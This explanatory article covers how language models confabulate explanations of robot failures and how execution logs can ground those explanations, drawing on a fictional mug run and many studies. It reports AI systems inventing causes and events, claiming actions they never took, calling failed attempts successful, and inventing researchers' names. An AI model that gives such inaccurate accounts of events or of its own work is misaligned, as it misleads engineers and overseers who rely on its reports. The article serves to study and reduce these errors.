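# Confabulated language-model explanations of robot failures and how to ground them in logs

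## What it means for a failure explanation to be confabulated

Robots fail often, and the record of a failed run is usually a long file of sensor readings and status codes that few people want to read. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to turn some record of the run into a few sentences about what went wrong. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built partly so that people could debug a robot without working through its logs.

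A language model can write a fluent account of a robot's failure whether or not it has the facts. The account is a *confabulated explanation* if some of the causes it names appear nowhere in what the robot sensed, computed or did. The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes the false memories that some patients with brain damage report in good faith.

The *explainer* is the language-model system that writes the explanation, and the *controller* is the software that chose the robot's actions. Sometimes one model does both, but often the explainer had no part in the run and writes about it afterwards.

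### The mug run

The following example is fictional. A robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf, and its log reads:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14.2 s | mug detected, confidence 0.91 |
| 17.5 s | gripper closed at width 61 mm, force 4.1 N (specified 6.0 N) |
| 21.3 s | during the move, gripper width falls to 0 mm |
| 24.8 s | "place" returns SUCCESS |
| 25.6 s | no mug seen on the shelf |
| throughout | arm contact sensor: no external contact |

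An engineer asks why the mug is not on the shelf. The explainer answers with five statements:

1. The gripper lost the mug at 21.3 s.
2. The gripping force was below specification.
3. A person bumped the arm.
4. The mug was wet.
5. The low force caused the drop.

A reader without the log would probably accept all of this, because grippers do drop things, people do bump into robot arms, and mugs do come out of the sink wet. The time stamp, given to a tenth of a second, makes the claims around it look measured too. A reader can't tell from the wording which statements have a log entry behind them, though the bump looks doubtful once the engineer reads the contact sensor's entry.

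*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a public transport robot that used a language model to answer unexpected questions from passengers. When the team asked it in early testing who was running the experiment, it gave names and email addresses of researchers who did not exist. The team recognized the answer as false because they were the researchers, but passengers could not have known.

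### What the log records

A robot's software consists of separate programs, or modules, that pass results to one another. One module turns camera images into object labels with confidence scores (the 0.91 above). Another plans a path for the arm, and another drives the gripper and reads back its width and force. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) lists typical actions for a household robot: move, segment the image, detect, find a grasp, grasp, lift, place. Each action's status code is 0 while the action is active, 1 once it has completed and −1 after an error. The *execution log* is the time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, computed, commanded and reported.

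The word "reported" needs some care because a status code means whatever the module's programmer made it mean. "Place" might return SUCCESS once the arm has reached the shelf and the fingers have opened, even if there was no mug in the gripper. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in simulation, with a language-model agent that writes and revises programs for a robot arm. The gripper closed on air without reaching a drawer handle, and the software call correctly reported that it had closed. The agent then blamed the failed pull on a mechanical stop in the drawer, and it reused that conclusion to end a second task involving the same drawer.

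Many robots choose their next action with a *behaviour tree*, a tree of conditions and actions that run in a fixed order. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how it works. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick enters at the root and travels down to the leaves. Each leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action, and returns Success or Failure (or Running, if an action has not finished). Branching nodes determine what runs next. A *sequence* node runs its children from left to right and returns Failure as soon as one fails. A *fallback* node also runs its children from left to right, but stops at the first success and returns Failure only if every child fails.

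Suppose the mug robot's tree is a single sequence: find the mug, grasp it, move to the shelf, place it, check the shelf. No leaf checks the grip during the move. When the fingers closed on nothing at 21.3 s, the robot carried on to the shelf solely because of this layout.

### Plausible, faithful, true

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), following Jacovi and Goldberg, defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning of the underlying model. For a robot, the relevant reasoning is that of the controller that produced the behaviour, whichever model writes the explanation. Truth about the world is a third standard, and an explanation can fail any one of the three while meeting the other two.

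An explanation can be plausible and faithful but still false. Suppose the object at 14.2 s was really a small paint tin that the detector labelled as a mug, and the explainer writes, "The robot reached to the left because there was a mug there." This is plausible, and it is faithful because the detection did send the arm to the left, but it is false because there was no mug. Changing the wording to "because its detector reported a mug there" would make it true as well.

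*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses a human version of the same problem. It starts from an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to take the rightmost pair and then explain the choice by its colour or softness. Bortolotti imagines Sylvia, who takes the rightmost pair because she believes it is the brightest. Her belief is wrong, but her account of her choice is accurate. Roberto takes the same pair because of its position but gives the same explanation as Sylvia, so only he confabulates.

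An explanation can also be plausible and true but unfaithful. Suppose the engineer picks the mug off the floor, finds it dripping, and works out that the water made it slip. "The mug was wet" is then plausible and true, but the robot has no sensor for water and nothing in its processing involved water, so the explainer was only guessing. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls the human equivalent "veridical confabulation". His example is a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did have it, although no doctor ever found it. One correct guess is no reason to trust the explainer's next answer. The explainer could have honestly presented the idea as a guess by writing that the mug may have been wet and that the robot had no way to sense it.

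Some explanations are faithful and true but hard to believe. "The robot reported a successful placement because 'place' checks only the position of the arm and fingers" is exactly right if the module works that way, but it sounds like a mistake in the explanation because the design is so odd. Bortolotti notes that the reasons people made up for choosing their stockings also sound more plausible than the real one, which was the stockings' position. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that when a language model explains a human decision, a coherent, psychologically literate rationale is evidence that the model can write rationales, but not that it has identified where the decision came from.

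Someone building an explainer usually can't check directly whether an explanation is true or faithful, but they can check whether it is *grounded*, meaning that an identifiable entry in the record supports each factual statement in it. This check is useful, but a grounded explanation can still be false, like the paint-tin explanation, which a detection entry supports.

A confabulated explanation is a plausible account of a failure, given without intent to deceive, that states causes or events the robot's processing does not contain. The account can still be true, as in cases like the wet mug. Bortolotti prefers "ill-grounded" to "false" as the test because a person without the evidence can be right by accident. Bernecker, who writes about memory, thinks even "ill-grounded" is the wrong test, because someone can have good justification for a confabulated memory. He locates the defect in the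 memory's lack of the right causal link to the past. If his view is applied to robots, an explainer that guessed "the force was low" without ever reading the log would be confabulating even if the guess matched the entry. A checker that compares statements with entries would not catch this.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of confabulation is an invented perceptual event, such as the person who bumped the arm. Language models also report actions they did not take. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026), a study of language models that edit virtual scenes, lists cases where the model claimed to have deleted or duplicated an object but had not, or had only partly done so. Users who relied on the message without looking at the scene would miss the error.

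An explanation can also give an invented reason for a decision. Suppose the engineer asks why the robot kept moving after 21.3 s, and the explainer answers that the robot judged a second grasp too risky, although the tree contains no such judgement. Love and colleagues measured something close to this with a simulated robot that runs memory exercises. They gave two language models a full description of the robot's behaviour tree, its variables and the record of the run, and asked why the robot had done one thing and not another. Under the simpler of two prompts, 188 of the 190 usable explanations from the smaller model, phi4, cited variables that did not exist. Some were near misses ("UserEngagementLevel" for the real "UserEngagement"), but others, like "CompletionStatus", corresponded to nothing. The larger model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did this in 8 of 195. Both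 models are small by current standards, so the rates probably don't apply to the best ones.

In the same experiment, even when the models picked a variable that was a real cause, they often gave it a value that did not match the record. Love and colleagues suspect the models had trouble finding the right figure in a long record. An explainer that gave the gripping force in the mug run as 2.1 N would be making this kind of error.

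The hardest confabulations to notice describe real events but wrongly link them as cause and effect. In the drawer case from Sun and colleagues, the agent correctly measured that the drawer moved 1.9 cm and stopped, but wrongly blamed a mechanical stop. In another set of runs, a program completed that task in 94% of its test trials. In another case, the agent correctly noted that a bowl's rim was 10.2 cm across, wider than the gripper's jaws, but wrongly concluded that the robot could not grasp the bowl. A program from a different set of runs completed that task 90% of the time. Checking the measurements would not have exposed either error. "The low force caused the drop" also links two log entries as cause and effect, and it takes an experiment to find out whether that link is right.

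### Lying and hallucination

Bortolotti distinguishes confabulation from lying because someone who confabulates believes their story is true, while a liar knows it is untrue or ill-grounded. She describes Henry, a patient with memory loss from frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he already had four children, he said, falsely, that they were adopted. An engineer who questions an explainer further about the person who bumped the arm may likewise get a second invention that supports the first.

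It is debatable how far the comparison with patients holds. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) calls it a structural analogy because the model returns statistically probable text without access to the causes that the text describes. Axelsson and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to say a language model holds a belief. The definition above avoids the question because it requires only that there be no intent to deceive. A model that reported a bump to hide its own mistake would be deceiving, which is a different and worse problem.

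"Hallucination" is the broader everyday word, covering made-up citations, wrong dates and wrong accounts of a robot's run, but usage varies. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for all of these errors, defining it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The lucky guess about the wet mug would not count under that definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes confabulation one subtype of hallucination: an error that persists no matter what is changed at the time of asking. If the bump disappeared when the engineer rephrased the question, it would be a "semantic illusion" under that paper's definitions. Comparing confabulation rates between papers therefore requires checking how each one defines the term.

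### What a wrong cause costs

People act on these explanations. Das and colleagues showed 45 online participants videos of a simulated robot failing. Participants who read an explanation that included the cause (the robot could not detect the object *because something was hiding it*) chose the right fix significantly more often than those who learned only which action had failed or got no explanation. Explanations also help software planners. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, correction plans for execution failures succeeded 79.1% of the time when the planner had the explanation and 41.9% when it did not. Presumably a false cause influences the choices of people and planners just as much.

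The right repair for the mug depends on the cause: increasing the grip force if it was too low, keeping people away from the arm if someone bumped it, or drying the mug if it was wet. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tests how well classifiers can identify such causes in a simulator, where objects slip out of a gripper because the grip is too weak, the object too heavy or the surface too slippery, and each cause needs a different repair. A classifier using the robot's force and gripper readings identified the right cause about 99% of the time. The best one using camera images managed about 55%, where chance is roughly a third, so an explainer that gets only the video is guessing much of the time.

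They then assign a cost to guessing. A correct repair costs 1 unit, and a wrong one adds 10 because the robot has to undo it and start again. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, acting on it costs 11 − 10*p* on average. Asking a person who is right 80% of the time costs 6 − 1.5*p* on average, including 3 units for the interruption. The two costs are equal at about *p* = 0.59, and below that the robot should ask. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 for acting alone and 5.4 for asking. These costs are assumptions, and a higher cost for asking would lower the threshold, but if an explainer sounds equally sure of every diagnosis, its user can't tell whether *p* is above or below it.

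When a robot learns from its failures, a wrong explanation can affect later tasks. Sun and colleagues studied an agent that keeps a library of lessons for later tasks. Once, its program failed to put a bottle in a basket in all 15 development trials, and the agent proposed the lesson that a narrow, top-heavy bottle cannot go in the basket. A second copy of the model tried the placement to test the lesson, also failed, and approved the lesson. The agent working on the next task in that scene cited the lesson, and its program failed all 50 test trials. In other sets of runs, though, programs placed the original bottle in 88% to 100% of trials.

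## Why language models invent causes of robot failures

In the mug run, the explainer had the log and still wrote that a person had bumped the arm. A language model might do this for several reasons. Some are still guesses, and researchers have measured the others mostly on related tasks, such as planning an action or judging from video whether a robot succeeded.

### Questions that assume a cause

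The question "Why did the robot drop the mug?" presupposes that the robot had the mug, that it dropped it, and that someone can say why. The log may not support all three assumptions. The most closely related measurements come from robot planning, where an instruction can refer to an object that isn't there.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a text list of the objects in the room, and asked which goals the robot should reach. With the original lists from one simulator, 1.0% of the objects GPT-4o named were not on the list. This rose to 36.8% when the team swapped in objects from an unrelated room, which included nothing the task needed. One model, told to place a book on a shelf in a room that held only a scanner, a table and a floor, wrote a goal with the book on the shelf. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate with the swapped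 lists, 6.0%, and sometimes declined the task. After feedback that named the invented objects, three small models still mentioned 25% to 42% of the absent objects, down from 66% to 71%.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. The right response was to point out the problem or ask. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, responding correctly to 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so for 16.5%, and better prompting raised its rate to 93.6%. Every instruction in the benchmark had something wrong with it, so this figure doesn't measure how many good instructions the same prompt would block.

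Neither study asked a model to explain a failure, so applying their results to "why" questions is an inference, though "turn off the monitor" and "why did it drop the mug?" go wrong in much the same way. Questions that don't assume something exists or happened seem much safer. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026) asked nine models whether a robot's software contained a component with a given name. Many of the names were fakes assembled from parts of real ones, and no model got any of these questions wrong. Before asking why anything happened, an engineer could similarly ask what the log records between 17 and 26 seconds.

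### Evidence that never reaches the model

A robot's sensors can miss a cause, as with the wet mug. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) studied a similar gap in *Which Hand Was Late?*, using a simulated two-armed robot at a locked door. The key springs back when released, so the door opens only if one hand holds the key turned while the other pushes harder than a threshold that no sensor records. In 119 of 758 attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak.

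If the hand with the key was late, the push met a locked door, and the force reading is the same whether or not that push would have been strong enough to open the door unlocked. Bonin and colleagues calculated that no method using the sensor data could distinguish these two cases better than a coin toss, and the classifiers they trained were about as accurate as a coin toss. If an explainer reports after such a run that "the push was also too weak", that claim is a guess, however good the model is.

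The explanation could instead be that the timing was wrong and the push may also have been too weak, which is enough to act on. Bonin and colleagues tested a policy that first corrected the fault the sensors could detect and then, if the door stayed shut, corrected both timing and force. It repaired 297 of 386 failures within two attempts, as many as a policy that knew the true cause. A policy that committed to a single cause repaired 211.

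In other cases the robot has the evidence but the model explaining the failure doesn't receive it. Pathak and Krishna showed six small, open vision-language models (language models that also take images) camera frames of failed grasps. None scored above 40%, which is the score for always naming the most common cause. When the researchers replaced the frames with ten lines of text summarizing the force and gripper readings, four of the six models passed 40%, and the best reached 54%. The gain is smaller than it sounds because the test had only 35 runs. Those four models got 16 to 19 right, compared with 14 for always naming the most common cause. Still, some of the models' apparent inability to diagnose failures came from missing data.

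Giving a model the evidence doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. Love and colleagues' models had the full record and still named variables that did not exist. Bonin and colleagues gave one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, two frames of each failed attempt. A simple classifier identified the late hand almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, but the model's yes-or-no answers depended on the wording of the question. Of three ways to ask whether the pushing hand had been late, one produced nearly perfect answers and another did worse than chance.

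Pathak and Krishna got a similar result by reordering the list of possible causes they gave their models, which included "cannot be determined". Qwen2.5-VL chose that option for every failed grasp when it came last, but for 3% to 6% of them when it came first. With that option first, the model picked whichever option was second in 33 of 35 runs.

### Familiar stories

A model that lacks the facts of a run can still write what usually happens in similar runs. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the soap and the washing machine from the object list for a laundry task, models tended to include the washing machine anyway, but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to how often things occur together, since washing clothes strongly suggests a machine. In another test, the task mentioned a printer that wasn't in the room, and a model gave it an identifier in the simulator's format,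 "printer.n.01_1". A reader would have trouble spotting such an invention among real log entries.

In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) tested how familiarity affects language models' explanations of failures. The failures came from software agents that had learned two well-known games by trial and error. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and it sometimes slips sideways. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a craft upright between two markers. The team collected 47 distinct failures from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander, and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one.

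A short prompt contained the end of the run. For Frozen Lake, this was the last move, with the grid before and after it. For Lunar Lander, it was the last 50 steps, each with the engine command, the reward, and eight numbers for the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contact. A long prompt added the game's documentation. Three models explained each of the 91 failures with both prompts, producing 546 explanations. The team then collected another 132 explanations of the Lunar Lander failures using a disguised short prompt, which left out the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers. GPT-5 scored all the explanations on six measures, including correctness compared with a person's explanation.

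When the prompt hid the game's identity, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became more concise and about as helpful or more so, but less correct. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 may have relied partly on what they remembered about the game from training, while DeepSeek-R1 worked more from the run it was given.

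But the name also carries legitimate information. Anyone who knows that the game is Lunar Lander knows that the craft should come down slowly and upright, and engineers use such background knowledge whenever they read a log. The long prompt includes documentation that spells this information out, so it provides a rough test of whether the models needed it. If they did, the documentation should have made them more correct. It did so only for Llama 3.2, so the idea that the name gave the model useful information fits quite well there.

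GPT-5 was more correct with the short prompt. This counts against the innocent reading, but only weakly, because GPT-5 probably learned the documentation in training and would gain nothing from a second copy as long as it had the name. The experiment did not test a prompt with the documentation but without the name. If GPT-5's correctness recovered with that prompt, it would show that the name had been supplying information.

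Whatever GPT-5 took from the name made its explanations more correct. Knowing how landings usually fail helps when a landing fails in the usual way, but it could mislead the model when the cause is unusual. A better test for confabulation would keep the name and use failures with rare causes, to see whether the model gives the common cause anyway.

The disguise was also mild. The researchers mention only the two changes, so labels like "fire main engine" presumably stayed in the prompt, and a model could easily recognize a lander from those. They say the changes may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge, and they call the differences relatively modest. Using GPT-5 as the judge is another weakness, since it may favour its own writing. This matters more for ranking the three models than for comparing GPT-5 with and without the name, where the same bias should apply to both. One of the researchers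 read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but they describe this as a plausibility check.

### Events that a vision model made up

Some invented details are already in the log before the explainer starts. The mug log's entry "no mug seen on the shelf" is the output of a vision model. If that entry is wrong, the explainer may carefully ground its account in the log and still describe a failure that never happened.

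*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. In one recording, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma-4-31B judged the attempt a success and wrote, in the verification step of its reasoning, that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another recording, a bunch of grapes appears to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera view, but two other views show it still on the table. Gemma reported that the gripper was holding the grapes.

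The team read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, so it could not estimate how often inventions like these occur. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most accurate verdicts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether small parts have made contact. In the reasoning the team read, Gemma tended to conclude that a task had succeeded even when its reasoning had raised doubts. Its reasoning about a toy at the mouth of a drawer included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong verdicts and 1,464 for right ones, although harder cases might explain both the extra length and the errors.

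Other models err in the opposite direction. *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested models as the checker in a robot system, which judges from camera images whether the last action worked. Gemini 3 Flash was right 100% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus 64.8% and GPT-5.2 58.2%. A typical error was to report that the object was not in the gripper after the robot had picked it up. Sorting three objects takes six checks, so a checker that is right 90% of the time gets all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the system logs these results, the explainer will then read that the robot missed objects it had actually grasped.

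In an example from *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL wrote that the object was not visible, but that the robot seemed to have moved it to the other bin, judging by the robot's posture and the task. The robot had never picked the object up. When judging whether the attempt had succeeded, the model correctly answered "No", which contradicted its own account. A test that scores only verdicts would have marked this response correct.

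It is less clear how often a separate explainer repeats another model's false report, because none of these studies planted a false caption in a log and counted the repetitions. Still, an explainer that receives only text cannot detect a false caption unless another log entry contradicts it. The same should hold for false reports from sound classifiers, but Navasardyan and colleagues left out audio, even where their sources had recorded it.

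Recent frontier models also have trouble naming causes from images. *F4R* (2026) compares several on a public set of robot failures, where the best, GPT-5.6-Terra, named the right cause 65.42% of the time. Claude models often attributed other kinds of failure to a wrong gripper position or angle. In *LabRobFail* (2026), which covers robots in chemistry laboratories, GPT-5.4 classified 38.54% of failures correctly, while a model trained for the task reached 73.21% in laboratory settings it had seen before. A wrong label is not quite the same as an invented event, but an explainer that starts from one will probably make up some details to go with it.

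### Long inputs

Models may also have more trouble finding values in a long log. Love and colleagues suspected this when their models gave real variables the wrong values. The study by Duits and colleagues lets us examine the problem more closely, and it is also the best evidence here that models can stick to a record.

The study uses ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software in which programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels ("topics") or request services from each other. The nine models were given a complete list of the nodes and connections in a system and told to use only that list, not to guess, and to say if something was missing. Each model answered 1,230 questions about three systems. The paper reports that 97.9% of the answers were correct, but its count of 300 wrong answers out of 11,070 gives 97.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes.

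Only three of the errors were clear inventions. When asked which topics a node subscribed to, Gemini 2.5 Flash added a wrong topic to the correct list. o4-mini named a service for a node that had none listed. When asked whether two nodes could communicate, Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on a nonexistent list of subscribers. There may be other cases, because the team checked only a sample of the correct answers by hand. Fifteen correct answers also left out the one connection that made them correct.

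Of the 300 errors, 249 concerned the largest system, which has 40 nodes, partly because the models answered far more questions about it. Nearly all the errors were on one type of question, whether a message could get from one node to another. On this type, the error rate was about 19% for the 8-node system and 27% for the 40-node one, so size does seem to matter, but less than the raw count suggests.

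In about half of these errors, the model overlooked some of the connections in the list, which is the kind of retrieval problem that Love and colleagues suspected. Many of the others are debatable, because the only link between the two nodes was a housekeeping topic that every node publishes to by default, and some models found it but decided it didn't count as a path. These rates may not apply to execution logs, because a time-stamped log is harder to search than a list of connections.

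### Answering when the record is silent

The public transport robot that Axelsson and colleagues built did much worse, although its prompt also told it not to make things up. The team had given its language model the background for its role in their study. When asked why it was in the vehicle, it still consistently made up details about the experiment, in addition to inventing researchers. When asked what the experiment was about, it added unrequested research questions that were not in its prompt. The team had expected small talk or harmless filler. They eventually had a human operator type the answers to unexpected questions, which caused long delays.

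This is an anecdote from early testing, without counts. It also differs from the ROS 2 study in the models, the prompts and the setting. Probably the most important difference is that the ROS 2 questions had answers in the input, while the robot had to handle questions nobody had prepared for. Axelsson and colleagues point out that adding more facts to the prompt would not have fixed the problem, because there would always be another unexpected question. Often nobody has prepared for a "why" question about a failed run either, so the input may not contain the answer.

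A common guess is that training causes this behaviour. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers during training prefer a specific answer to "the log does not show the cause", the model will learn to give specific answers. Some of the results above fit this idea. Most models in the study by Yeke and colleagues went along with most of the faulty instructions. In Pathak and Krishna's study, the two models examined most closely never asked a person the open question "what went wrong?" and instead asked about a particular cause, even after answering that the cause could not be determined.

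But models can also say that information is missing. In 14 answers in the ROS 2 study, a model stated that it could not tell whether a node used a service because the list did not include that information. Yeke and colleagues got large improvements from prompting alone, which shows that the models already had the ability but not why they hadn't used it by default. Testing the training explanation would require training copies of the same model with different rewards for admitting ignorance, then comparing their explanations of the same failures. None of these studies did that, so the training explanation remains a conjecture for robot failures.

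## Recording a run and condensing the log for a language model

Whatever makes language models fill gaps, a builder can leave them fewer gaps by having the robot record the facts an explanation might need and then passing those facts to the model. This is difficult because the full record of a run can take up many gigabytes.

### What to record

Robots that use ROS 2 can save the messages on chosen topics to a file called a rosbag, which engineers can replay later. One topic, /rosout, carries the text messages that programmers wrote for debugging, and some explainers read nothing else. To check an explanation of the mug run, an engineer would need more than that:

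| What the robot saves | What it would settle in the mug run |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images as well as object labels | Whether the object at 14.2 s was a mug or a paint tin |
| Each module's inputs and outputs | Whether the module that chose the grasp had the right size for the mug |
| Return codes and their definitions | Whether SUCCESS from "place" meant that a mug was on the shelf |
| Commands as well as measured results | Whether the software asked for too little force or the gripper failed to deliver it |
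| Software versions and settings | Whether the engineer is reading the same "place" code that ran that day |
| Time stamps from synchronised clocks | Whether the gripper lost the mug before or after some other event |

Raw readings matter because nobody can recover them from an interpretation. If the log keeps "mug detected, confidence 0.91" but not the image, an engineer may never find out that the object was a paint tin. Sun and colleagues address this by tagging each entry in their event log with its source: "proprio" for the robot's own readings and the results of software calls, "vision" for measurements from the depth camera, and "inferred" for conclusions drawn from the other two. When a gripper missed a bowl, the log recorded that the jaws had closed to 4.0 mm, that the camera detected no surface between the finger pads, and that the nearest surface lay 2.6 cm further on. The diagnosis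 "empty close" followed these measurements and was tagged "inferred", so a reader who doubted it could check the measurements it was based on.

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder that saves 15 topics from a simulated robot in a hospital. They include the map, the planned path, the laser readings, the camera images, the status of the behaviour tree's nodes, the speed that the software commanded and an estimate of how the robot actually moved. If the robot stops in a corridor, an engineer can compare the last two to see whether the software told it to stop or something kept it from moving. None of the topics includes software versions, so the engineer would have to save those separately.

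The camera in that setup produced about 26 images a second at roughly 1 MB each, or about 95 GB an hour. Few builders will keep all of that for every run. One compromise is to keep full images only for the seconds around each grasp, release or error, but then a failure that nobody anticipated may have no images.

Sensors also report at very different rates. To align their robot's data, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, divide each run into steps of 0.2 seconds and take the reading nearest in time from every sensor. Two events that fall into the same step lose their order. Clocks that disagree are a worse problem because they can reverse the order of events. If the contact sensor's clock were half a second behind, a bump just after the mug fell would appear to come before the fall, and any reader would take the bump for the cause.

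### When a missing entry counts as evidence

The mug log records neither a bump nor water. The engineer can treat the missing bump as evidence that none happened, because the contact sensor would probably have registered one, but she can't conclude anything about water, because the robot had no sensor that could detect it.

The absence of a log entry is evidence against an event only if a working sensor would have recorded it. Suppose the engineer initially gives a 20% chance that someone bumped the arm, and the sensor registers 95% of bumps and never raises a false alarm. After reading "no external contact", the engineer should lower that chance to about 1.2%. In general, if an event has prior probability *p* and such a sensor registers a share *d* of these events, the probability after no detection is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). With no sensor, *d* is zero and the probability stays at *p*.

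The log needs a separate entry for whether the sensor was working. If a module writes only when something happens, its log is empty whether it crashed or detected nothing, so it's better to have it report "no contact" at regular intervals. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) for missing frames, blank images and invalid readings, since not all errors reach /rosout.

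Software can also leave out of the log an event that the sensors detected. In the system by Sun and colleagues, the log includes only objects that the robot's own program had asked the vision module to find. If an unexpected bottle blocked the gripper, the depth camera might register a surface there, but the log would not identify it as a bottle. Wang and colleagues drop every object beyond a set distance from the robot. Without information about these filters, an explainer could easily write that nothing was in the way. A builder can at least list in the prompt what the log covers and what it doesn't, so that the explainer has some basis for writing "the robot could not have sensed this".

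### A tamper-evident black box

After an accident, someone might have a reason to edit the log. The design by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, SHA-256, which turns a message of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing the message changes the number, and in practice nobody can find a different message that gives the same one. The recorder links the hashes into a chain:

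*h*₀ = SHA-256(32 random bytes)

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by message *i*)

Because each hash includes the previous one, changing a message changes every hash after it. The robot signs the hashes and sends them to a small program on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers hold copies of). The messages stay in the rosbag. To check the rosbag, an auditor recomputes the chain and compares the last hash with the one on the ledger. The experiments used a simulated Ethereum network.

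The robot produced messages faster than the recorder could hash them all, so the recorder hashed only some. Hashing more often protected the record better but made the recorder lose more messages. With one hash for every 10 messages, it could lose over 30% of the messages on topics that carried around 100 or more a second. With one for every 100, it lost less than 5%. The team also tried hashing every message on the slowest topics and as few as one in 1,000 on the fastest, which kept losses below 10%.

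If the recorder hashes only one message in 100, somebody could change the other 99 without affecting the chain. Deleting one of them would probably be noticed, because it would shift the count and make the auditor hash the wrong messages. A message that the recorder lost was never in the chain.

A message with a valid hash can still be false. If the detector labelled a paint tin as a mug, the ledger confirms only that the detector reported a mug. Anyone who controls the robot's software could also send false messages before the recorder hashes them. Even with an honest operator, the hashes don't cover the steps that turn the rosbag into an explanation. A program first converts the rosbag into readable text, and some of that text is interpretation, such as inferring an obstacle from a change in the planned path together with the laser readings. A search step then picks passages from the text,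 and a small language model, Llama 2 7B, writes the answer. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues' claim that their explanations always rest on trustworthy, tamper-proof information is therefore too strong.

The errors the team found came from these later steps. GPT-4 compared 288 answers with reference answers and judged roughly three quarters or more correct in each of three test scenarios. In one scenario, an obstacle blocked the only door on the way to the first goal, and the robot cancelled that goal. The explainer sometimes failed to report the cancellation. The team suspects that the search step retrieved the wrong passage because the text contained many passages about the same goal.

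### Fitting the record into a prompt

Giving the explainer the full text of the log avoids dropping any lines. Current models accept very long inputs, so this often works for /rosout messages, but the model may overlook the line that matters. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested how well 14 models summarised failures of IT systems from synthetic logs, which averaged 56,000 lines and were each modelled on a real incident report. The best models reconstructed the overall incident well but were weaker at supporting their claims with evidence and at tracing how the incident developed, which is usually what someone asking why a robot failed cares about most.

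Most of a robot's record isn't text, and giving a language model the raw numbers seems to work less well than summarising them first. Wang and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o all the sensor and planning data directly. Their own system, which summarises each kind of data first, explained failures 11% better than that, and 29% better than a version that also used images. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. In the same study, people who saw graphs of every sensor reading beside the robot's video did no better at finding and explaining failures than people who saw only the video.

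Another option is to keep only recent events. One prompt in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes to the explainer what the robot did in the past five minutes. If somebody had lowered the mug robot's grip setting that morning, a five-minute window would leave out that change.

#### Retrieval

Many systems search the log for lines that seem relevant to the question. An embedding model turns the question and each piece of the log into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the system adds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's to the prompt. *explainable_ros*, a package developed by David Sobrín-Hidalgo and Miguel González-Santamarta and listed on Ecosyste.ms, works this way and uses a second model to re-rank the results.

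A search for the log lines most similar to the question can miss the line that explains the failure. For "Why is the mug not on the shelf?", the closest lines in the mug log are probably "no mug seen on the shelf" and "mug detected". The decisive line, "gripper width falls to 0 mm", mentions neither a mug nor a shelf. Without it, the explainer has no record of what happened between detecting the mug and finding the shelf empty, so it is more likely to invent a cause, such as a bump. A builder can reduce this risk by always including every entry from the seconds around the failure, however little it resembles the question.

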